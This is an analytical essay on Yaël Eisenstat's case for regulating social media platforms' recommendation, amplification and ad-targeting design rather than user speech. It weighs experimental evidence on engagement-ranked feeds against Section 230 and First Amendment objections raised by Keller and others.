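# Yaël Eisenstat's argument for regulating platform design rather than policing speech

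## Who Eisenstat is and which dispute the argument enters

Yaël Eisenstat is a former CIA officer and diplomat who ran election integrity work for political advertising at Facebook in 2018. She argues that the law should hold social media companies responsible for how their products recommend, target and spread material, not for what individual users post. She thinks taking posts down is the companies' own job, but how they build and make money from their products is an appropriate subject for legislation.

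### How a large platform works

Content moderation deals with particular posts and accounts. On a platform such as Facebook, people and, to a large extent, software check posts against the company's rules. If a post falsely announces that a polling station has closed, they may remove it, label it or restrict who can see it.

If the post stays up, its reach depends heavily on a recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts, groups or accounts each user sees. On Facebook, this software estimates what each person is likely to react to and puts that near the top of their feed. The extra reach a post gains this way is called amplification, and it can increase the post's audience from forty people to four million.

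Advertisers can instead buy reach, using ad targeting tools and the company's data about its users to choose who sees a message. A campaign can show one claim to young renters and a conflicting claim to retirees in the same town, and the two groups may never learn of each other's ads.

Platforms make their money from engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Users pay nothing, so the customers are advertisers, and every extra minute a user stays gives the company more room for ads and more data for targeting them. Eisenstat described this model in DWT's *Project W* (2023), an interview with the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Engineers train the algorithm to keep people on the platform as long as possible, but Eisenstat did not think anyone had set out to make users angry. Strong positive emotion also keeps people scrolling, while mild emotion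 does not.

### What the law says

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government from abridging the freedom of speech. It protects much false speech, with limited exceptions such as defamation and fraud. It does not bind private companies, so Facebook may delete a post that Congress could not outlaw.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. A person defamed in a Facebook post can sue its author but generally not Facebook, whereas a newspaper that prints a defamatory letter may be liable for it. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

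Eisenstat does not object to the original purpose. In *A Former Facebook Insider on Why It's So Hard*, a 2019 interview for Slate, Eisenstat told O'Leary that a person who puts illegal material on a website built with Squarespace, a site-building service, should be responsible for it, and that Squarespace should not. Eisenstat's doubts concern companies that go beyond hosting and select what people see.

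### Remove more, or censor less

Most of the public debate over social media is about moderation. One side wants companies to remove or correct more content. In 2019 Vanita Gupta, then head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said that Facebook's exemption of politicians from its content rules and fact-checking would do "irreparable damage to our democracy". Eisenstat quotes her in *How to combat online voter suppression*, a 2020 Brookings commentary. The other side calls removal censorship and sometimes objects even to labels. When Twitter labeled Donald Trump's claims about mail-in ballots in 2020, he threatened the company's Section 230 protection.

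People who care about free expression disagree about content moderation. FIRE's *So to Speak Transcript*, from a podcast on free speech, records a debate that the writer Jonathan Rauch had proposed on whether companies have a positive obligation to moderate what they host, sometimes even by viewpoint.

Eisenstat thinks both camps focus on the wrong problem. In the Slate interview, Eisenstat rejected the "freedom of speech versus censorship" frame and called misinformation in ads an important question but also "a distraction" from the business model. Eisenstat reasons that Facebook's software already picks what each person sees, so if the company invokes free speech to defend its feed, it is defending its own selection. Deleting bad posts one by one, which Eisenstat called "whack-a-mole", doesn't change how the software makes that selection.

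Eisenstat also cares about content rules. In Michigan Public's *Ex-Facebook employee says company has known about disinformation problem for years* (2021), an NPR interview, Eisenstat blamed the spread of election lies on both software that steered people into extreme groups and the decision to let politicians break rules that bound everyone else. The second complaint is about moderation, but Eisenstat does not think government should do the moderating. In the interview, Eisenstat says that decisions about what to take down are "definitely not government's area" and that platforms lack "basic guardrails" on how they work and earn money.

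### From counter-extremism to Facebook

Eisenstat came to the subject from security work. She worked in government for 13 years, until 2013. During that time she served as a diplomat in Kenya, worked along the Somali border with communities that officials thought susceptible to extremist recruitment, and was a national security adviser to then Vice President Joe Biden. In East Africa, she tried to understand what makes a person open to an extreme message and at what point someone can still talk them out of it.

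Around 2015 Eisenstat began to see the same process among Americans and to warn about it publicly, calling the breakdown of civil discourse the country's biggest existential threat. Social media was one of several suspected causes. According to PEN America's *These Disinformation Trends Worry Expert Yaël Eisenstat* (2024), Eisenstat had already publicly criticised some of Facebook's decisions and business practices before the company made contact. Eisenstat therefore joined Facebook already partly persuaded that social media was contributing to the problem, and the months there tested that suspicion.

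Facebook offered Eisenstat a job in April 2018. By Eisenstat's account, the offer came one minute after Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, finished testifying to the Senate and promising to take elections seriously. The title was head of Global Elections Integrity Operations, but a new boss changed it to manager on the second day. The job also covered less than the title implied. It was on the advertising side of the business, and other people handled elections for the policy team and the news feed. Eisenstat worked there from June to November.

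Eisenstat then held fellowships at Cornell Tech, the Berggruen Institute and elsewhere, and most of the writing that made Eisenstat known as a critic of platforms dates from those years. In October 2022, as Iowa Public Radio's *Yaël Eisenstat* (2022) records, Eisenstat became a vice president of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation founded in 1913 to fight antisemitism, and head of its Center for Technology and Society. In that role Eisenstat spoke for ADL, which had its own programme on online hate, and statements from that period do not always match what Eisenstat argued alone.

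Just Security's *Yaël Eisenstat* lists a senior fellowship at Cybersecurity for Democracy, which Eisenstat took up after ADL. Eisenstat then directed policy and impact work at New York University's Cybersafety Research Center, and by late November 2026 was chief executive of NGO-ISAC, through which US nonprofits share information about security threats. NGO-ISAC has more than 500 member organisations and more than 80 technology partners, including Google and Microsoft. Its daily work deals with phishing and intrusion, which are only distantly related to the regulation of feeds.

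### The plan to scan political ads

The best-known episode of Eisenstat's months at Facebook took place in 2018, as the US midterm elections approached and a civil rights audit of the company was under way. Facebook was not scanning political ads for false information about voting, and her team worked with several other offices on a proposal to do so. The plan never went into use. Eisenstat (2023), in *Written Statement, U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted for ADL, adds that AI systems would have done the scanning and calls the plan "absolutely achievable".

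The team targeted only false statements about voting itself. Eisenstat considered facts about voting the most basic and least disputable kind of election information. The date of an election is a settled fact, unlike a prediction that a candidate's tax plan will create jobs. In the Brookings commentary, Eisenstat listed false dates, locations and procedures among the forms of voter suppression that a mix of machine learning and human review can catch fairly easily.

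The proposal set off what Eisenstat called a fierce debate. Opponents wanted more data on how common voter suppression was on the platform, and they asked whether a solution would work worldwide. Senior leadership rejected the plan, saying in part that it did not "scale globally". Companies with users in nearly every country ordinarily prefer to build one tool and run it everywhere. Eisenstat replied that each election has its own rules and local realities, so waiting for a tool that fits them all meant never acting. On the missing data, Eisenstat argued that even one ad with false voting information, which Facebook would be paid to run, could badly damage both the election and the company.

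Some evidence suggests that Facebook was not simply indifferent to voter suppression. On 16 October 2018, three weeks before the midterms and while Eisenstat still worked there, Meyer (2018) reported in *Facebook Has a New Plan For Fighting Voter Suppression Tactics* that Facebook intended to delete some of the lies used to keep people from voting. AdExchanger's *Facebook Bans Ads That Promote Voter Suppression* reported that the company went further before the 2020 election, banning ads that called voting useless or told people not to vote and acting against ads that gave the wrong election date or claimed that people could vote by text message. Such bans work only if they are enforced, and Eisenstat's plan was about enforcement. Still, the later rules suggest that Eisenstat's team had picked a reasonable target and that Facebook could eventually adopt rules without a perfect global solution.

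Under the plan, software would have checked the content of ads and flagged false claims. The plan would not have changed how Facebook ranked posts, its targeting tools or how it earned money. If the leadership had agreed, the plan would have improved the moderation of paid speech, a kind of remedy Eisenstat now considers secondary.

Yet Eisenstat drew a lesson about the business model. In *Dear Facebook, this is how you're breaking democracy*, Amara's transcript of a 2020 TED talk, she argues that a company will never deal with the harm if it keeps adjusting its content policy without asking how "the entire machine is designed and monetized."

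The episode only partly supports that lesson. Eisenstat has explained the refusal in more than one way. The Brookings commentary says that it looked at the time like the result of "typical tech company operational priorities". In October 2021, speaking to Nawaz, Norris and Holmes in *Facebook's leadership had no appetite to fact-check political ads, combat disinformation*, she gave a political explanation for the wider reluctance to fact-check political ads: leaders had already decided not to fact-check the sitting president because they wanted to keep their standing with whoever held power. Neither explanation depends on engagement. Direct profit from the ads explains little either, since political advertising brought in a very small share of Facebook's revenue, as Eisenstat accepted in the Slate interview. The business model could still have contributed indirectly, since a company that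 measures itself by growth plausibly has little patience for slow work done country by country, but a single rejected proposal cannot establish this.

Eisenstat worked in advertising at Facebook and concedes in the TED talk that the job did not involve working directly on polarization. Eisenstat is therefore a first-hand witness to how Facebook handled political ads, but claims about what the ranking software does to users have to rest on other evidence.

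### The *Washington Post* essay and Facebook's reply

Eisenstat made the case to a wide audience on 4 November 2019 in a *Washington Post* essay, *I worked on political ads at Facebook. They profit by manipulating us.* Facebook had recently announced that it would not fact-check politicians' ads. Critics were demanding that it do so, and Twitter had just said it would drop all political ads.

The essay took neither line. As quoted by Business Insider, it blamed Facebook's way of making money, which relied in part on giving lies a wider audience and on selling advertisers "dangerous targeting tools". Eisenstat agreed with Zuckerberg that a permanent ban on political ads would be a mistake, and had told Slate shortly before that a ban would hurt small parties most because incumbents, especially under authoritarian governments, already have access to the media. The essay called for suspending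 political ads until Facebook could be more open about targeting, and for laws aimed at the platforms' incentives and business models. It also said that some colleagues at Facebook were keen to take on misinformation in ads, but that people higher up resisted and accused Eisenstat of "creating confusion".

A second episode from 2018 is easy to confuse with the scanning plan. Eisenstat asked on an internal forum why Facebook used fact-checkers on some ordinary posts but not on ads. Engineers and project managers responded with ideas, but senior leaders showed no interest. In 2019 Eisenstat specified that this had been a question, not a recommendation. Two years later Eisenstat spoke more harshly, telling NPR of being "pushed out for these kinds of ideas", where the Brookings commentary had said only "I left the company".

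Facebook has not answered most of this. It did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked about the essay, though Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, were defending the ads policy at the time, arguing that private firms should not censor politicians. In October 2021, after a leak of internal documents led to Eisenstat's return to news programmes, the company gave NPR and PBS statements about the 2020 election. Facebook listed steps it had taken, such as labelling candidates' posts, pausing new political ads and removing the original "Stop the Steal" group, and said that responsibility for the attack on the Capitol lay with those who broke the law and those who incited them. The statements did not address the 2018 plan, so the account of its rejection rests on Eisenstat's word, which has been consistent about the main facts but less consistent about the motives.

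Facebook briefly seemed open to change on ad targeting, the part of the essay closest to product design. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's political ads policy comes under more scrutiny* (2019) mentioned reports that Zuckerberg was unwilling to change the fact-checking policy but open to banning microtargeting, the practice of aiming ads at narrow slices of the population. When Facebook updated its voter suppression rules in June 2020, Eisenstat noted in the Brookings commentary that the announcement contained nothing about the targeting of political ads.

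## What Eisenstat wants regulated, and the reasons given

Eisenstat makes the fullest case for design regulation in the 2020 TED talk. Design regulation means attaching legal duties or liability to how a product works rather than to particular posts. Eisenstat acknowledges that anger, mistrust and hatred are old in America, but argues that social media has "dramatically tipped the scales" and that governments should hold the companies accountable for their part.

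### Spreading, steering and targeting

In Amara's transcript, Eisenstat wants companies to be held responsible for how their recommendation engines spread misinformation and extreme rhetoric, how their algorithms steer people towards such material, and how people use their tools to target others with it.

The talk doesn't define spreading, steering or targeting. Spreading means the software shows a person's post to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Steering means the software suggests one group or account after another to a user, so a parent who joined a page about school closures can end up among people who think vaccines are a plot. The two overlap, since the same recommendation algorithm can do both. Targeting means an advertiser pays to reach an audience it picks. A law could restrict ad targeting without regulating the feed, or the reverse.

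Eisenstat traces all of this to a product built around engagement. A company that measures its success by engagement and user growth has no reason to reward listening, or to add enough friction that people stop and notice their own reaction before they share. On this view, leaving out that pause is a design decision, just as including a share button is.

### The premises

Eisenstat's argument starts with the advertising model, which rewards companies for keeping people engaged. Few people dispute that, but she makes a stronger claim in the talk, that the companies' bottom line "depends on provoking a strong emotion to keep us engaged". That is too strong as a general statement, because recipes and football highlights hold attention too. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that strong emotion is more profitable than calm.

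Eisenstat infers from this that ranking for engagement favours inflammatory and false material, and says that "lies are more engaging online than truth". In the talk, Eisenstat cites as evidence a *Wall Street Journal* report on an internal Facebook presentation from 2018, according to which the company's own algorithms helped extremist groups grow and polarized users. In a later speech in Barcelona, summarised in Mobile World Capital's *Yael Eisenstat*, Eisenstat said disinformation has always existed but the internet changed its scale and "the incentive structure". The premise about ranking most needs testing, because it is a factual claim about what the software does and much of the rest of the argument depends on it.

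Facebook's standard reply was that it is only a mirror to society, which Eisenstat calls an attempt to deflect responsibility. Her criticism is right about ranking and targeting. These are the company's own acts, even when users wrote every word, because Facebook decides what its software maximises and builds and sells the targeting tools. However, users also shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow.

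If a platform's ranking causes false posts to spread, content moderation doesn't remove the cause, which is why Eisenstat calls it "whack-a-mole". The ranking gives the next false post the same advantage as the one moderators deleted, and people who write for an audience learn what kinds of posts spread.

Eisenstat does not expect companies to fix this voluntarily, partly because of the rejected 2018 plan but mainly for economic reasons: "The markets keep rewarding them, and they're not breaking the law." She says thousands of Facebook employees sincerely believe in the product, so her complaint is more about incentives than character.

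### A worked example

Suppose a platform scores every post for every user with this formula:

Score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share)

Here P(like) is the software's estimate of the chance that this user will like the post, and the other two terms work the same way. All the numbers, including the weights, are invented, but the method is ordinary. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), a commentary on regulating recommendation algorithms, describes systems that add up the likelihood of several kinds of engagement, rank by the total and then adjust for things like variety.

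Two posts compete for the top of a voter's feed the night before an election. One accurately states where and when to vote. The other falsely and angrily claims that officials have moved the polling station to keep people like this voter away.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score | Likes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate notice | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| False, angry post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

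The false post scores more than three times as high, so it ranks first. If the company ranks posts by likes alone, the notice ranks first instead, and nobody has to judge which post is true.

The false post would rank above the notice even without the heavy weights on comments and shares. With a weight of one on everything, the false post scores 0.15 and the notice 0.10. Some of the comments may come from people pointing out that the post is false, but the formula still counts them. The formula doesn't favour falsehood as such, since a true and infuriating report that officials had moved the polling station could score just as well. Likes are also engagement, so ranking on likes alone is a smaller change than the one Eisenstat asks for.

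Suppose a campaign pays to show the false post to 20,000 young renters in two districts. The campaign, not the feed formula, chooses those people, using the company's data and tools. Older homeowners who might have corrected the claim never see it. Switching the feed to likes alone would not affect this ad.

### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

ADL's *From Bad to Worse* (2023), which Eisenstat helped publish while running the organisation's technology centre, was one test of the premise about inflammatory and false material. ADL and the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, created six fictional users: two men and two women aged 32, and two 14-year-olds of unstated gender. Researchers gave each user accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, searched for 50 terms ranging from "Flat Earth" and George Soros to video games, and followed or liked some of the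 top results. They then recorded recommendations over 30 days. In each pair, one user clicked on what the platform suggested and the other did not.

Facebook, Instagram and Twitter recommended antisemitic material to all six personas, and far more of it to those that clicked. Instagram recommended accounts spreading Nazi propaganda to a 14-year-old persona. YouTube recommended no antisemitic material.

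Six accounts with no other history can't show how often real people meet such material, and ADL acknowledges that the personas may not behave like real users. The researchers also didn't compare the recommendations with a feed that ignored engagement. The study is better evidence that platforms steer users, because three of them suggested something much worse based only on an interest in conspiracy theories.

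The YouTube result supports the foreword, in which Eisenstat and Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project wrote that companies "have a choice in what to prioritize". It fits less well with her prediction in the talk that algorithms designed to keep people engaged "will continue to feed us the poison". YouTube also sells advertising, so a company can apparently pursue engagement and still keep antisemitism out of its recommendations, at least in a test of this size.

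In a companion study, ADL found that Facebook had automatically created business pages for some hate groups, including neo-Nazis. This is a clear case of a company's own act, because Facebook's software creates a page when a user lists an employer, school or place that doesn't have one.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. A standard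 deviation measures the ordinary spread of the ratings, and a difference of 0.2 is usually called small. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, which weakens the defence that a feed merely gives people what they want.

Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, allowed a cleaner experiment. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that a team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts for engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less room to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Bluesky's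 users lean left, so the figures may not apply to other networks.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users of X, formerly Twitter, would see in each type of feed. In the algorithmic feed, posts from political activists were 27 percent more common and posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common. Entertainment posts were also about a fifth more common, so outrage was not the only kind of content that increased.

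These three comparisons give good support to the claim that engagement ranking promotes angry and hostile politics. They did not measure whether the posts were false, and the evidence that engagement ranking promotes false content is weaker. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists as a common misperception the idea that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to false content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that chronological feeds may increase the share of untrustworthy items, the opposite of what Eisenstat's premise would suggest.

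Ranking can still affect how many lies people see. Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the 2020 election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* presents evidence that the changes systematically reduced misinformation. This shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation, but not that ranking for engagement was the main reason people saw it.

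### What it does to beliefs and behaviour

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran large experiments that tested four changes on real users: a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources and no political ads. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarization. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but did not detectably change their attitudes. The comparison with the ordinary feed is complicated, because Facebook's emergency changes had already cleaned up that feed for part of the period.

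Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed none of the political attitudes they measured, but switching the other way moved users' opinions to the right. For instance, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

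The algorithm had led the new users to follow conservative activists, and people who already followed such accounts kept seeing them after the algorithm was turned off. If Facebook worked similarly, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect the effect. One weakness of the X study is that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, it is the best evidence for Eisenstat's worry about steering. Users did not become more hostile to the other party, a result the TED talk does not predict. Their opinions moved in one direction, which reflects what X's algorithm promoted in 2023 and may not happen on a platform that amplifies both sides.

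Partisan hostility did change when researchers altered how many hostile posts people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025). After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension re-ordered participants' feeds as they scrolled. A language model identified posts expressing, for example, support for political violence or contempt for the other party, and the extension moved those posts down for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder.

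Piccardi and colleagues equate this two-degree shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, which makes it sound bigger than it is. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no such change. In the 2024 version of the paper, an exploratory analysis found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, though politics in general drew more than other subjects. The experiment therefore shows that hostile content does some harm, but it is not direct evidence that engagement ranking puts that content on top.

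In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, though the researchers had not expected an error in that direction. They did not post, like or share differently. According to Northwestern University, Brady concluded that over two months such ranking shapes the "informational environment" more reliably than it shapes what individuals do.

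These findings fall well short of Eisenstat's claim in her talk that platforms are "manipulating and radicalizing so many of us". The measured effects on attitudes are small or zero. But experiments like these are poor at detecting rare events, such as the turn to violence that Eisenstat, a former counter-extremism officer, worries about. If a feed pushed one user in ten thousand towards violence, a trial with a few thousand people would almost certainly miss it.

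### The remedies

Besides liability, Eisenstat wants governments to insist on transparency about curation, amplification and targeting. In the talk, she also names four changes that Facebook could make voluntarily: ranking by a metric other than engagement, slowing viral posts, ending personalised political messages, and no longer recommending conspiracy theorists, hate groups and people who spread disinformation.

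Transparency rules would do little if companies could satisfy them with generalities. European law already requires large platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommendation algorithms, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that these disclosures give only limited information. The institute wants companies to publish every source of data, the weight each one gets and the metrics by which they judge their product teams. In the worked example, the company would publish the 1, the 5 and the 10. The institute also proposes that companies exempt a group of users from design changes for a year or more and publish how that group fares compared with everyone else. Neither measure would change a feed, but people who have never worked at Facebook could check claims like Eisenstat's.

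Replacing engagement with another metric goes further. Stray and colleagues ran the largest independent trial of a similar change. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Some of these promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change across a whole platform might have a larger effect.

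The commercial cost was small. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. This complicates Eisenstat's view that companies will not change because engagement is profitable. The 2020 experiments found that a chronological feed reduced engagement, but a milder change may reduce it very little. If companies still refuse a milder change, revenue alone doesn't explain why. Platforms could also base feeds on what users say they value. When Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed, it contained less anger but possibly more of what users already agreed with.

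To add friction, Eisenstat suggests guardrails that stop certain content from going viral before someone reviews it. A platform might, for example, hold a post once it reaches 10,000 shares. The 2020 experiment that reduced reshared posts found no effect on attitudes, but slowing a false claim about polling hours would be worthwhile even if it changed nobody's politics. However, the reviewer has to decide whether the post may spread further, which is content moderation at a later stage. A prompt that asks every user to wait before sharing avoids this problem.

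Eisenstat also wants platforms to stop delivering political messages with the personalization techniques "they use to sell us sneakers". If a campaign had to show the same message to everyone in a town, its opponents could see it and answer. Removing political ads had no measurable effect on attitudes in 2020, which suggests that such ads ordinarily do little to persuade people. But that result is little evidence about the harm from sending a false polling address to a few thousand chosen voters, who could lose their vote without changing their opinions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that limits on personalization make good material harder to find. Eisenstat's limit covers only politics, however, so defining a political message would be the harder problem.

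Eisenstat says Facebook could do its part without becoming what it calls "the arbiters of truth". That is true of adding a pause before sharing, changing the weights or ending personalised political ads. It is doubtful for her proposal to stop recommending conspiracy theorists and people who spread disinformation, because somebody has to decide who they are.

The experiments that reduced hostility face the same difficulty, because the ranking changes that have worked so far depend on assessing what people say. Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the X study, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team "didn't remove anything", partly because of concerns about censorship. But a language model still assessed the content of each political post. The alternatives that worked best for Stray and colleagues also relied on software that rated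 the tone of posts or on a list of approved news sources. Chronological feeds require no such judgement. They contained less outrage on Bluesky, but switching people to them did not reduce polarization on Facebook or X.

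## Whether design can be regulated without regulating speech

Facebook may stop recommending a conspiracy theorist for any reason, but the First Amendment generally bars Congress from ordering it to do so. A change that Facebook would be right to make voluntarily can therefore be unconstitutional to require by law. Eisenstat offers some changes as advice, but her central demand is that platforms be held legally responsible.

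### The 2021 proposal on Section 230

Eisenstat made the legal proposal in a *Harvard Business Review* essay in January 2021, shortly after a pro-Trump mob stormed the Capitol. Its first step would be to clarify who should benefit from Section 230. According to the summary in beSpacific's *How to Hold Social Media Accountable for Undermining Democracy*, the law "has been vastly over-interpreted to provide blanket immunity to all internet companies".

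Eisenstat's reasoning depends on what counts as an intermediary. A web host stores what its customers give it, while Facebook, as Eisenstat describes it, nudges users towards whatever keeps them engaged, connects them to hate groups and recommends conspiracy theorists. The Lowdown Blog's *Yael Eisenstat reports in Harvard Business Review* (2021) quotes Eisenstat as calling it "absurd" to class such companies as "internet intermediaries" and give them immunity.

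Congress could take immunity away from any company that recommends content, but Facebook would then be liable for every defamatory comment on its site, even one that only four people saw. That would contradict Eisenstat's own principle that users are responsible for their posts. Congress could instead keep immunity for hosting and remove it only for recommending, which fits her argument much better.

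Neither version would create any liability by itself. Section 230 is a defence, and a plaintiff who gets past it still has to show that the company broke some other law. Most political lies are legal, and so is recommending a group whose members believe them. Many lawsuits over the harms Eisenstat described in the TED talk would therefore get past Section 230 but still fail.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether Section 230 immunity covers recommendations, but left the question open. On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it rejected a nearly identical claim under anti-terrorism law, holding that running an algorithm that treated the group's material like everything else did not amount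 to aiding an attack. The Gonzalez family's claim looked likely to fail for the same reason, so the justices sent the case back.

### Keller's objection

People who want to regulate amplification often argue that free speech does not include a right to free reach, and that nobody has censored a post if it stays up. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who worked for Google until 2015, disputes this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, written before the *Gonzalez* ruling. A private company can host a post and refuse to spread it, but Keller argues that government restricts speech when it restricts how far a post spreads.

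Her main precedent is *U.S. v. Playboy*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that cable operators limit access to a pornographic channel. Congress had not banned the channel, but the justices held that burdens based on content must pass the same strict test as bans. The government must show a compelling reason and choose a rule that restricts lawful speech as little as possible. A law that made Facebook move certain lawful posts down the feed would face the same test as a law that made it delete them.

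Keller's second precedent is *Smith v. California*, in which the Court rejected strict liability for selling obscene books because a bookseller who feared liability would also stop selling lawful ones. Platforms have the same incentive, and a user may never find out that a platform has moved their post down the feed. In 2018, Congress removed immunity for claims involving prostitution and sex trafficking, and Craigslist responded by closing its personal ads.

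This is a serious problem for the better version of Eisenstat's proposal. A feed ranks every post, so a company that lost immunity for recommending unlawful material could be liable for anything in its feed. Keller expects such a company to either stop ranking posts or exclude whole categories of them. She adds that if software could reliably recognise illegal speech, the sensible law would require companies to remove it, not just stop promoting it.

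Keller considers privacy and competition law the most promising routes to regulation, because they give users more control over their data and their feeds without favouring any message. She also sees some promise in a "circuit breaker", a numerical limit on how fast any post can spread. Even that would affect breaking news more than other speech, because breaking news spreads fastest. It could have slowed the spread of the video of George Floyd's death.

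Keller also doubts that advertising is as important as critics like Eisenstat believe. Election lies spread widely on WhatsApp, which at the time had no ads and no ranking, and supermarkets put gossip magazines by the till because people will pay for them. She thinks the deeper problem is software that ranks by what people click on, however it is funded. That would leave intact most of Eisenstat's case against engagement ranking, but it weakens the claim that the business model is the root cause.

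### When the feed is the company's own speech

The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. It expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

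The hypothetical scoring formula that ranked a false post about a polling station above an accurate one is close to the kind of feed the Court did not rule on. It counts likes, comments and shares, regardless of what a post says. Real feeds combine such formulas with rules on content such as nudity and hate speech, and a company would argue that the combination is its own expression.

Eisenstat's argument that ranking is Facebook's own act partly helps the company here. A federal appeals court accepted a similar claim in August 2024 in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers the speech of others, did not protect it. But the First Amendment protects a company's own speech, so showing that a feed is the company's choice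 strengthens its constitutional defence even as it weakens its immunity.

Eisenstat's requests therefore differ a good deal in how well they would hold up in court as laws. A pause before every share is probably the safest, since it treats all posts alike. Changing the ranking metric also doesn't require judging what a post says. Keller nevertheless expects trouble if the state makes a platform replace its preferred algorithm with a chronological one, because the platform could no longer convey even a message as mundane as "I predict you'll like this". *Moody* does not settle whether that objection would succeed for a feed that ranks posts by engagement alone.

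Courts would almost certainly strike down a law against recommending "hate groups", because someone would have to define the term and most groups that fit it are lawful. A law requiring platforms to hold viral posts for review has the same defect if it specifies what the reviewer must stop, but a plain numerical cap might survive.

A ban on personalised political ads would regulate speech by its subject as well as platform design, and courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A privacy law that limited the use of personal data in all advertising would be easier to defend. It would also cover a campaign that targeted 20,000 young renters with a false polling address, and no one would have to decide what counts as political.

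### Rules for features

Another answer is that parts of the product act on users whatever the posts say. When Meta ended fact-checking in the US in January 2025 and presented the change as a return to free expression, Eisenstat publicly rejected that framing. Eisenstat gives a fuller reply in *For Meta, The Mask Is Off*, an essay published in The Contrarian after two jury verdicts in March 2026. Eisenstat writes that infinite scroll, autoplay and the timing of notifications "have nothing to do with content moderation". Companies build these features to produce behaviour that serves the business, and an injured user can complain about that behaviour without complaining about any post.

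Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks this line between design and publishing is "illusory", because social media consists of other people's content and design is how a publisher presents it. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. He says nobody would be addicted to it, even with the same scroll, autoplay and notifications.

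Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, which reports both objections, reverses the thought experiment. It imagines a platform that keeps its posts about self-harm and eating disorders but makes users tap for each new one, doesn't autoplay videos and sends no notifications. Platformer expects that fewer people would come to harm. Neither thought experiment is evidence, but the second answers the first. Masnick shows that infinite scroll can't do the damage alone, but such a feature can still add to it. A ban on notifications to teenagers after midnight would not change any post.

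The reply works for features that control how easily or how long people watch, but much less well for the software that decides what they watch. Platformer concedes that an Instagram algorithm promoting only educational material would change both the content and the design.

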